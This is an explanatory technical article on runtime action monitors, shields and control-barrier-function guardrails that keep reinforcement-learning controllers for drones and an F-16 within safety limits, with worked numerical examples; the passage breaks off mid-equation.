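# Runtime action monitors for reinforcement-learning controllers in path and flight control

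## What an action monitor does and how it can err

A runtime action monitor checks an automatic controller's commands while a vehicle is moving, before they reach the motors or control surfaces. Its designers set limits in advance, such as a minimum altitude or a maximum load on the wings. When a command would take the vehicle past a limit, the monitor changes the command, switches to a simpler controller or warns a human. Engineers mostly fit a monitor so that they can use a controller they cannot fully verify. The general design, in which a monitor and a trusted backup bound the behaviour of an unverified controller during operation, is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists "safety filtering", "sandboxing" and "active safety" among the names that different fields use for much the same idea.

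The monitor works the same way whether a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot produces the command. Some of the best records of monitors in service come from aircraft flown by human pilots, but the case for a monitor is strongest when the controller was trained by reinforcement learning.

### How a learned controller arrives at an action

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The controller, usually a neural network, tries commands in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that commands that led to high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a function that turns what the vehicle senses into a command. A controller trained this way is called a learned controller, and one command at one time step is called an action.

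Ten times a second, for example, the sensors supply an estimate of position, speed and attitude, the network turns those numbers into an action, and the vehicle moves a little before the next reading. The action may be a roll rate, a load factor (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight) or a waypoint to fly to. This computation may not contain a rule such as "stay above 150 metres". If training took altitude into account, it did so through the reward, and a penalty for flying low discourages low flight without ruling it out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-written reward can overlook details that turn out to matter, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy, because learned controllers do poorly in situations unlike those they met in training.

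Testing helps, but it cannot cover every input a controller might receive. If a controller has ten inputs and each is divided into 100 levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a simulator that tried a million of them every second would need about three million years. Test flights also take too long to show that failures are rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard, under which a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than a century to log that many hours. Testers choose their samples carefully, and neighbouring states often give similar actions, but a neural network offers no general assurance that they will. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that testing and verification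 before deployment leave a residual gap, since a vehicle in an open environment will meet conditions and interactions that nobody anticipated.

A monitor makes the verification problem smaller. To verify the monitor, engineers need to reason about altitude, speed and braking, but not about how the network's outputs depend on its mission. This work gets no harder when the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after the network is retrained.

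### One command through the loop

The monitor sits between the learned controller and the actuators. It receives the vehicle's current state and the controller's proposed action, and outputs the action that the actuators carry out. Hobbs and colleagues call the proposed action the desired input and the monitor's output the actual input. In their account, the monitor should first keep the vehicle within its limits and otherwise stay as close as possible to the controller's proposal.

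For example, a drone's controller might propose accelerating downwards at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The monitor uses this acceleration and the drone's current height and speed to predict the drone's state at the end of the step. If the predicted state is acceptable, the monitor passes the action unaltered, as happens nearly all the time in a well-matched system.

If a proposed action fails the check, the monitor can intervene in several ways. It can clip the action to the limit, for example by reducing a proposed acceleration of 12 m/s² to 10 m/s². It can replace the action with one from a backup controller, a simple and trusted controller that only brings the vehicle to a safe condition, perhaps by applying full upward thrust. It can also reject the action and disengage the learned controller, in which case something else has to fly the drone. Krasowski and colleagues also describe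 action masking, in which the learned controller chooses only among actions that have already passed the check, so it never proposes an unsafe one.

Any of these interventions may come with an alert to the operator (the safety pilot, remote pilot or test driver who supervises the vehicle). There is little need for an alert when the monitor trims a command by two per cent, but an alert is essential when the monitor disengages the controller and the operator has to take over. Some monitors only issue alerts. The operator is then the backup controller, so the operator's reaction time is part of the calculation of what is safe.

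The monitor can sit at different levels of the control system. An unmanned aircraft has a mission planner that assigns tasks, a flight management system that sets waypoints, a guidance law that turns waypoints into manoeuvres, and an inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design with a separate monitor at each level. The action to be checked ranges from a task or waypoint at the top, where the monitor has seconds or minutes, to a control-surface command at the bottom, where it has milliseconds.

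At any level, every command to the actuators has to go through the monitor. If the learned controller has a second route to the motors, it can send unsafe commands that the monitor never checks.

### Why a fixed range is not enough

The permissible action set is the set of actions that the monitor lets through. The simplest version is a fixed range, such as vertical accelerations between −10 and +10 m/s², with the monitor clipping anything outside it. A fixed range requires almost no computation and prevents extreme outputs, but it doesn't account for the vehicle's position.

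A vehicle descending at 20 m/s towards an altitude floor, with engines that can accelerate it upwards at 10 m/s², needs 20 m to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its acceleration, or 400/20). If braking begins half a second late, the vehicle covers another 10 m first and needs 30 m in all. A command to keep descending at 20 m/s is therefore harmless 100 m above the floor. At 25 m, the same command is still well inside any sensible fixed range, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Even if the backup controller reacts at once, the half-second delay before braking means that the vehicle will go through the floor at 10 m/s.

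At 25 m the vehicle is still above the floor, so a check on altitude alone would report no violation. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no rule now can lead to states from which no later action will avoid a failure. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. The safe set is smaller and contains the states from which some available control keeps the vehicle within its limits from then on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

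For the descending vehicle the safe set has a simple formula. With height *h* above the floor, downward speed *v*, braking acceleration *a* and reaction delay *τ*, a state is safe when

*h* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ*.

The monitor can now predict the height and speed an action would produce one step ahead and check whether that state satisfies the formula. The permissible action set therefore changes with height. The table shows this for a vehicle descending at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, a delay of 0.5 s before the backup takes effect, and commands ranging from 10 m/s² upwards to 10 m/s² downwards.

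| Height above the floor | What the monitor lets through |
| --- | --- |
| 100 m | Every command in the range |
| 33 m | Downward acceleration up to about 3.9 m/s², and all braking |
| 31 m | Only braking of about 4 m/s² or more |
| 30 m | Only braking of about 8 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | Nothing: the vehicle has already left the safe set |

Within three metres the monitor goes from permitting a mild downward push to insisting on hard braking. (These figures are a worked illustration and describe no particular aircraft.)

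The size of the safe set depends on the backup controller as well as the vehicle. If the backup brakes at only 5 m/s², the 30 m becomes 50 m, and the learned controller loses 20 m of usable airspace. A real aircraft moves in three dimensions with many more variables, so a simple formula for the set is hard to find. Designers either compute the set beforehand with methods that need more computation, often accepting a set smaller than the true one, or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check whether it stays within the limits, as in the Guardrails flight tests on an F-16.

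### Switching, latching and filtering

Pairing an untrusted controller with a trusted one goes back to the Simplex architecture, which was developed for industrial software, not machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories and defence systems that ran on outdated software because nobody dared to replace it. In one anecdote, a plant never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. Their remedy was to let new software run the equipment while a simpler safety controller supervised it. They divided the equipment's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between, so that the safety controller could act before a mishap. They also routed the new software's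 communications through the safety unit, which could then lock out faulty software. To demonstrate the design, they balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs in the control code while it ran. By their account, the audience could improve the pendulum's performance but could not make it worse.

The best-known statement of the idea is Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Zheng and colleagues recently put a learning-based controller in the high-performance role and let it act only while it passes a runtime monitor's safety checks, with a verified controller ready to brake, hover or abort. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a similar system around neural networks for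 a pendulum and a small rover. The monitor and safe controller ran on the same computing platform as the networks but were isolated from them.

Plain Simplex switches between two controllers. When the check fails, the backup controller takes over, and when the check succeeds again, the learned controller resumes, perhaps only a tenth of a second later. The backup brakes for one step, the predicted state returns to the safe set, and the learned controller resumes and proposes the same descent, so the check fails again. Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid alternation chatter. It wears out actuators and jolts passengers. More seriously, Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even where each would be stable alone. A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses a stricter threshold for handing control back to the learned controller than for taking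 it away. The work on drone geofences and recovery switches discusses at length where to set the threshold for taking control away.

A latching monitor keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met: a fixed time has passed, the vehicle has reached a particular configuration, or a human has looked at the problem and given control back. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, which supervises a human pilot, latches briefly, holding its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Latching eliminates chatter, but a single false alarm then causes a whole manoeuvre, or ends the mission if the release requires a reset on the ground.

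A filtering monitor keeps using the learned controller and changes its command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle in the safe set. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe action nearest to the controller's proposal. Krasowski and colleagues call this action projection. If the controller proposes braking at 3 m/s² and the required value in the table above is 4, the filter applies 4, whereas a switching monitor would apply the full 10.

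Many filters still act suddenly. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing designs, whether they replace the action or project it, do nothing while the safety margin exceeds a threshold and intervene when it falls below. A smoother rule limits how fast the margin may shrink. Suppose the margin is the vehicle's height minus its stopping distance, ignoring reaction delay, and may shrink at a rate of at most *γ* times its current value per second. A vehicle descending steadily at 20 m/s loses 20 m of margin per second. With *γ* = 0.5, the margin must be at least 40 m, so if the stopping distance is 20 m, the filter begins to slow the vehicle 60 m above the floor. With *γ* = 2, a margin of 10 m is enough, and the filter waits until 30 m. A switching monitor with the same braking power would wait until about 22 m and then apply full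 braking.

The designer uses that single coefficient to trade freedom against comfort. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) reports the same pattern in simulated trajectories around obstacles. Larger values of *γ* let the vehicle pass closer, smaller values make it more cautious, and neither produces sudden switching. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, their filtering monitors were slightly more conservative than their switching ones. Filtering also needs more computation and a good mathematical model of how each command changes the margin. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmarks on an inverted pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, however, simply replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Those tasks are small, and the ranking may not carry over to a full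 aircraft.

### Ways of being wrong

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm (Type I error) is an alert or intervention when no unsafe outcome would have followed. A missed unsafe action (Type II error) is an action that the monitor allowed and that led, or would have led, to a violation.

Misses and false alarms are linked through the model inside the monitor. Suppose the descending vehicle is carrying a heavy load and can brake at only 8 m/s², while the monitor is still set for 10. The vehicle now needs 35 m, but the monitor requires only 30, so it will pass actions at 33 m that it should have stopped. If a cautious designer assumes 8 from the start, the monitor steps in about 5 m too early on every flight with a light load. Krasowski and colleagues state explicitly that a monitor backed by a mathematical proof may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one. This guarantee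 holds only if the model covers everything relevant about the vehicle and its surroundings; otherwise, the monitor can produce both false alarms and misses.

A monitor can miss unsafe actions even when its model is correct. A failed sensor can supply incorrect data, so that a correct check gives the wrong result; Hobbs and colleagues recommend separate tests for missing signals and implausible values. A monitor that simulates the backup manoeuvre at discrete instants can overlook a violation between two of them. The limits may also omit a hazard, as when a monitor enforces a minimum altitude but does not check for a crane that rises above it.

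Which error is worse depends on the vehicle and the job. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door with a fighter aircraft. If the door fails to detect a person in the way, it can injure them, but reopening for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so lift designers accept plenty of false alarms. An unnecessary pull-up in a fighter may ruin the mission, and the designers of Auto GCAS set a very low acceptable rate of false alarms.

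A nuisance activation is an alert or intervention that the operator finds unneeded or too early, even if the monitor followed its rule correctly. Suppose a pilot intends to level off at the last reasonable moment, and the monitor pulls up one second before that. This is a nuisance activation even if the pilot was overconfident and the monitor was right to intervene. Auto GCAS uses a design criterion based on this idea, under which a recovery is nuisance-free if it comes after an alert pilot would already have manoeuvred. With a learned controller and nobody on board, there may be no such pilot to consult, so designers need another standard for "too early".

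False alarms are also hard to count, because labeling an intervention false requires establishing what would have happened without it. This is easy in a simulator, where one can rerun the same flight with the monitor off. In a real flight, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise once the monitor has intervened.

Even a correct intervention can disrupt the mission by making a drone arrive late, an aircraft break off its manoeuvre or a camera lose its target. Hobbs and colleagues propose several measures for comparing monitors: how many seconds or time steps the backup spends in control, how far the executed command departs from the proposed one, whether the monitor acts only near the limit or also far from it, and how large the safe set is. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses a measure related to the last one, comparing monitors by the set of states in which each stays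 inactive. None of these measures captures the effect on the mission, which has to be measured separately. The monitor also adds cost, complexity and parts that can break. Hobbs and colleagues advise against fitting one where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A monitor can have very low error rates and still produce mostly false alerts, because unsafe actions are rare. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

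A monitor that checks ten actions a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe, the monitor misses 1% of unsafe actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe ones, and every detection produces an alert.

| In one hour | Total | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe actions | 3.6 | about 3.6 | 0.036 |
| Safe actions | about 35,996 | about 36 | about 35,960 |

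The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of safe actions and 99% of unsafe ones. Even so, the operator gets nearly 40 alerts an hour, of which only 3.6, or about 9%, are correct. The monitor misses an unsafe action roughly once every 28 hours.

Improving the learned controller lowers the share of alerts that are correct. If only 1 action in 100,000 is unsafe, correct alerts fall to about 0.36 an hour while false ones stay at 36, so only 1% of alerts are correct. The vehicle is safer, but an operator who judges the monitor by its alerts has even less reason to believe the next one. To make half the alerts correct in the original example, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.01%.

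The calculation treats each check as a separate event, but in practice both correct detections and false alarms come in runs. A bad descent that lasts two seconds can trigger twenty detections in a row, which the operator would experience as one alert, and a stretch of badly mapped terrain can trigger a similar run of false alarms. Counting episodes instead of checks can therefore raise or lower the percentages considerably. This makes a false-alarm rate hard to interpret without its denominator. In this example, 0.1% of checks is 36 false alarms an hour, whereas most operators would never see one if the rate were 0.1% of flights.

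## Action sets computed in advance: shields for a delivery drone

A drone flying between buildings in wind has no single formula for its permissible actions, unlike a vehicle descending towards a floor, where one formula covers every height. But if the drone chooses among only a few moves at a time, engineers can compute the permissible actions for every situation before the flight and store them. Researchers call this kind of monitor a shield, and its computation shield synthesis. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to learned controllers, aiming for shields that interfere only when safety requires it.

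*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building or another aircraft. The drone moves across a grid one cell at a time (north, east, south or west), and the wind may carry it off course. An action here is a choice of path, not a motor command. All the experiments in this section ran in simulation, without an operator.

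### From a safety rule to a stored table

Engineers start with a rule about what must never happen and write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. "The drone never collides" becomes G ¬*collision*, where G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". A shield enforces safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation is clear once 30 minutes have passed, but "reach the target eventually" is not, because a late drone may still arrive. A shield can help with the second rule only indirectly, for instance by blocking moves that would leave too little battery for the trip.

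The engineers also need an abstract model of the drone and its surroundings, usually a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the moves available in each, and the probability of each result. In Könighofer and colleagues' grid, a drone that chooses north in cell 4A reaches 4B with probability *p* and otherwise drifts into 5B, which contains a building. The model leaves out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address, so it is much smaller than a full model of the task.

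For an absolute guarantee, engineers drop the probabilities and model the problem as a two-player game in which the wind is an opponent that always picks the worst result for the drone. An algorithm first marks the collision states. It then marks every state where, whatever move the drone makes, the wind can push it into a marked state in one step. The algorithm repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the shield allows a move only if all its possible results lie in that set.

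This worst-case view can rule out everything. If a sensor might fail, the imaginary opponent makes it fail at every step. The probabilistic form accepts a small risk instead. For each state *s* and move *a*, it computes

risk*ₕ*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *m*ₕ₋₁(*s′*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and *m*ₖ(*s′*) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within *k* more steps, assuming the drone makes the safest choices from then on. For an unsafe state *m* is 1, and for any other state with no steps left it is 0. The shield allows the move if its risk is at most a threshold *ε*. The horizon *h* is usually finite, because over unlimited time even a rare failure becomes nearly certain. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting it to the mission time, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

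The output is a table with one row per state. In flight, the monitor converts the sensor readings into a state and looks up its row. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a Python library that computes the table from a model file, a one-line temporal-logic query and a threshold. Someone still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge can take considerable effort.

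### Three lanes beside a building

A small example grid, which can be worked by hand, shows how the threshold affects the table. Three lanes of airspace run north to south, with a long building to the east. The westernmost lane is sheltered from the wind, the wall lane is beside the building, and the middle lane is between them. At each step in the middle and wall lanes, there is a 5% chance that a gust carries the drone one cell east, whatever move it chose. The layout is invented, but Könighofer and colleagues use the same wind probability in a demonstration. The horizon is three steps, including the present move.

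The calculation works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the lowest possible crash risk is 5% in the wall lane and zero in the other two. With two steps left, the wall lane's risk is still 5%, because a drone that escapes west on the first step cannot crash on the second. The middle lane's risk is 0.25%, the chance of two gusts in a row. These values give the three-step risk of each move from the middle lane. The last four columns show what the shield does at different thresholds.

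| Move | Risk over three steps | *ε* = 5% | *ε* = 3% | *ε* = 0.3% | *ε* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 0.05 × 5% = 0.25% | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| North or south | 0.95 × 0.25% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.49% | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| East | 5% | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Moving east only takes the drone into the wall lane, so the move's 5% risk comes entirely from the next step. At a threshold of zero, no action is left. The game calculation gives the same result. Its first pass marks the wall lane, its second marks the middle lane, and its third marks nothing new. An absolute guarantee would require the drone to stay in the sheltered lane.

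### Small risks that add up

The shield applies its 3% threshold to each decision separately, so the chance of crashing during a flight can exceed 3%. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four steps. At each step the controller can make a harmless move or a risky one with a 10% chance of failure, and the rule limits the total risk to 10%. After a risky move succeeds, the controller could still choose only harmless moves from then on, so the shield allows another risky one. A controller that takes all four risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because the known alternative, which also counts risks already survived, tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

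Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always cap the total risk without interfering with some acceptable controllers. In a simple version of their counterexample, a vehicle has an equal chance of ending up in either of two places. In each place, a reckless move always fails and a careful one is harmless. The limit on total risk is 50%, so a controller that is reckless in only one place meets it. In any single run, the shield has evidence from only one place. If it allows the reckless move in both places, a controller that is reckless in both can fail every time. If it blocks the move in either place, it interferes with a controller that would have met the limit.

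Heck and colleagues therefore use shields that are safe but not perfectly permissive. These at first allow only the safest moves, then add moves from recorded flights as long as the worst-case total stays under the limit. The table gives results for a drone-delivery task on a 13 × 8 grid. The controller chose its moves for reward alone and, with no shield, had a 24% chance of crashing.

| Shield | Crash risk, limit 5% | Moves allowed | Crash risk, limit 20% | Moves allowed |
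| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute guarantee | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each move | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built up during flights | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built up from earlier flights | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a threshold on each move blocked nearly four in five moves at the stricter setting and none at the looser one, where it broke the limit. The two shields that track history stayed within both limits, but at the 5% limit they blocked about three in four moves. With no shield, the same controller avoids a crash in 76% of flights, so many of the blocked moves would probably have done no harm.

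The history-based shields' unnecessary blocking is clearer with a more cautious controller. Without a shield, this controller had only a 1.4% chance of crashing, far below the 20% limit, yet the history-based shields blocked between 14% and 19% of its moves. The shield that applies a threshold to each move blocked none. All the shields ran fast enough for a drone that picks a new cell every second or so. Even the slowest answered about 700 queries a second on a server processor, including simulation time, which is far more than the drone needs.

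### Offering safe moves or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses. Pre-shielding is the action masking described earlier, with the allowed moves taken from the table. In post-shielding, the monitor replaces a proposed move if the table does not list it as allowed. At a 3% threshold in the middle lane, a pre-shield limits the controller to west, north and south. If the controller proposes east under a post-shield, the monitor substitutes one of those three moves.

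Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the controller, which was trained on the mission and can pick the allowed move that best serves it. But it needs a learning algorithm with a version that accepts a mask, and Könighofer and colleagues note that only some have one. Post-shielding works with almost any controller but needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. Pranger and Könighofer list three options: a fixed safe action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the controller itself rates highest.

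Post-shielding can also corrupt training. Suppose the controller proposes east, the shield substitutes north, and the drone earns a reward for getting closer to its target. If the training software credits that reward to east, the controller learns that flying towards the building is rewarded and proposes it more often. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by crediting the reward to the move the drone actually made. The controller then learns that north was a good choice, but it still learns nothing about east. They acknowledge that a shield can hurt learning in this way, because experience of unsafe states can help a controller generalise. Later simulations of continuous control measure how well such controllers fly after the monitor is removed.

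The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield also affects what an operator can learn from the flight log. A post-shield records every action it overrides, so engineers can see whether a retrained controller proposes unsafe actions more often. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, so there are no rejected proposals to record, and the log can look the same whether the controller would have flown into the wall at every opportunity or never.

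Könighofer and colleagues tested pre-shields in two grid worlds. In the first, the controller had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which they modeled in the shield as trying to collide with it. Across five training runs, the shielded controller never broke the safety rule and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one. The unshielded controller received a penalty for each violation and eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

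The second test added the 5% wind, a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. The unshielded controller learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the shielded controller still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded one. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly all the way round, and its final reward was lower. Tolerating a little risk therefore allowed a much shorter route, though the shield in this test had the correct wind probabilities.

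### When the world departs from the model

Outside such a test, engineers have to estimate the wind, and the guarantee covers only their estimated model. Suppose they estimate a 5% chance of a gust in the three-lane example, but the true chance is 10%. Moving east then carries a 10% risk, and a shield with a 5% threshold will miss this unsafe action even though it follows its table exactly.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the probabilities are estimated from limited data. Its method computes a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, then builds the shield for the worst value in that range rather than for the observed frequency. If a gust moves the drone once in 20 trials, the observed frequency is 5%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, even the safest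 move from the middle lane has a risk of about 6%, so a 3% threshold rules out every move. If gusts move the drone in 50 of 1,000 trials, the interval narrows to roughly 3.7% to 6.5%, and west, north and south are all allowed again.

They compared the two approaches on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate, though their controllers often earned high rewards. The robust shields met it whenever they could be built, but at first they reduced reward. With too few samples, no shield could satisfy the requirement. Each result averages only three training runs, and the tasks are far simpler than flight.

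Collecting more data will not help if the world changes afterwards. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, address this with two checks derived from a computer-checked proof that a model of the vehicle is safe. The controller monitor tests whether the proof covers the proposed action in the current state. The model monitor uses the action and the states before and after it to test whether the vehicle moved as the model's equations predict.

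The heavily loaded vehicle from the previous section can brake at only 8 m/s², although its monitor assumes 10. If it brakes fully for 0.1 s while descending at 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 19 m/s, but the actual speed is 19.2. The controller monitor does not flag this, because braking is an allowed action, but the model monitor detects the 0.2 m/s discrepancy. If this happens during ordinary braking early in the flight, there is time to respond, but if the vehicle first brakes hard at the last permitted moment, it is already too low to stop.

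A failed model check is a better reason to alert an operator than a failed action check. When the controller proposes a forbidden move, the monitor can replace it within one time step, and the operator has nothing useful to add. With a reckless controller this could happen in most time steps, as in Heck and colleagues' results, and an operator alerted each time would soon learn to ignore the alerts. When the model check fails, the stored table may be wrong for every state, including those where the controller is behaving well. The monitor has no correct table to switch to, but an operator can end the mission, widen the margins or land the drone.

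Fulton and Platzer's algorithm contains no such alert. When the model check fails, it lifts the restrictions and lets the learned controller try any action, because the proof no longer justifies them. That makes sense for learning in a simulator, but on a real drone it would remove the monitor just when conditions had become unfamiliar. Handing over to a backup controller and alerting the operator would be safer.

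They tested the method on a simulated car using adaptive cruise control, which had to follow another car without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, they started the learned controller from each of 12,848 positions where a crash was avoidable. With the monitors it never crashed, while without them it crashed from 10,492. Safety didn't make it good at the task, however. The monitored controller lost the leading car from 12,375 positions and followed it properly from only 473, although that was still better than the 72 for the unmonitored one. (Their text claims that the monitors reduced the number of times the car fell behind, but their table shows the opposite.)

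With an added 5% chance of a sudden shift in the gap between the cars, which the model did not include, the monitored controller crashed from 5 positions. In a further test, raising the disturbance from 5% to 50% increased the crashes from 3 to 41. The monitors therefore still worked well when conditions differed slightly from the model, but they no longer provided an absolute guarantee of safety.

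An alert based on the model check also needs some tolerance. Speed sensors may be off by 0.2 m/s in normal use, so a strict comparison would alert the operator constantly, while a loose one would detect the heavy load late. A model with probabilities needs a different test, because a single gust is consistent with it. The monitor would have to count gusts over many steps. If the model predicts gusts on 5% of steps and the monitor records ten in 50, they are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

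Neither check detects a crane missing from the map, because the crane does not affect how the drone moves until the drone hits it. Cameras can detect objects that the map lacks. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used an image-based object detector to give a controller monitor the positions of objects. The system avoided every unsafe state in four simulated environments. Their proof assumes that the detector locates each relevant object to within a fixed error, that the models of the surroundings and the controller cover everything that can happen, and that a safe action is always available. The first assumption is hard to meet outdoors, where a detector may miss a thin wire, although they call all three mild.

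### Large tables and empty rows

A more detailed model reduces some of these errors but makes the table larger. A 21 × 15 grid has 315 cells. Two drones on it can occupy about 99,000 (315²) combinations of positions, three about 31 million, and four nearly 10 billion. Adding altitude, speed and battery charge multiplies these numbers again. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel. In its tests, this saved time and preserved the shield's properties. Coarser cells also make the table smaller, but each row then covers many real positions, and a table that is safe for the worst of them will block harmless moves in the others.

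Some rows may contain no allowed action, even when the model is exactly right. In the three-lane example with a 5% threshold, the shield allows the drone to move east into the wall lane because the calculation covers only two further steps there. Once the drone arrives, the calculation again covers three steps. The safest move is then west, with a risk of 5% + 0.95 × 0.25%, or about 5.24%, so no move meets the threshold.

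The designer has to decide beforehand what happens when no action is allowed. Pranger and Könighofer's software falls back on the move with the lowest risk, which here is west. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a predefined action such as braking or landing. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) avoids the problem by building a fallback into the proof. In its example, braking is always allowed, so the set of allowed actions is never empty. Braking is a natural choice for a car on a road, but a drone that stops and hovers in the wall lane stays exposed to the wind. Its risk over the next three steps is 9.75%, nearly twice that of moving away.

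## Limits on load factor, altitude and position: the Guardrails tests on an F-16

A stored table suits a drone that picks one of four moves, but it would be far too large for an F-16, whose state takes eight numbers to describe even in a simple model. A monitor can instead calculate during the flight whether the aircraft can still avoid danger. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, called Guardrails, and its tests on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomous flight software.

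A human pilot flew the aircraft in every test, with instructions to try to exceed the limits, and no learned controller took part. The paper's introduction also presents Guardrails as a supervisor for AI flight controllers, but the flights tested it only against a pilot who was trying to defeat it. The team made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points, which are planned manoeuvres with set limits. As far as the team knows, nobody had flown this type of monitor on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

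### Writing down the limits

Each limit has a safety function, a number that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

| Limit | Safety function | Value in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum load factor | *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ | 0.2 g |
| Maximum load factor | *N*ₘₐₓ − *N* | 4 g |
| Altitude floor | *H* − *H*ₘᵢₙ | 18,700 ft |
| Altitude ceiling | *H*ₘₐₓ − *H* | 22,700 ft |
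| Geofence | **n** · (**p** − **p**₀) | A straight boundary |

In the last row, **p** is the aircraft's position on the map, **p**₀ is a point on the boundary, and **n** is a unit vector pointing from the boundary into the permitted airspace. The product is the distance to the boundary. Guardrails converts this distance into a time to collision, because a distance of 3 km is much safer for an aircraft flying along the boundary than for one flying straight at it.

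To enforce several limits together, the monitor takes the smallest of their safety functions:

*h* = min(*h*₁, *h*₂, …).

If the smallest of the functions is positive, the aircraft is within all the limits. For example, at 20,000 ft the aircraft is 1,300 ft above the floor and 2,700 ft below the ceiling, so the floor sets the minimum. The functions need a common scale because otherwise 12 seconds to the fence, a comfortable margin, would count as smaller than 1,300 ft. The choice of scale also determines how early each limit begins to affect the flight.

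Guardrails treats load factor separately, with a fixed range. The pilot's stick requests a pitch rate, which the software converts into a commanded load factor *u*. In the monitor's model of the aircraft, the actual load factor *N* follows the command with a short lag *τ*:

d*N*/d*t* = (*u* − *N*)/*τ*.

Under this equation, the load factor approaches the command without overshooting it. If the command stays between 0.2 and 4 g, the load factor does too. The monitor therefore only has to clamp the command to this range, which is the same at every altitude and speed.

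A floor is a state limit, which no clamp can enforce, because the acceptable commands depend on the aircraft's height and dive angle.

### Whether a turn would still succeed

The theory behind Guardrails generalises the earlier rule that limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. A safety function *h* is a control barrier function if, at every state inside the limit, some available command satisfies

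d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

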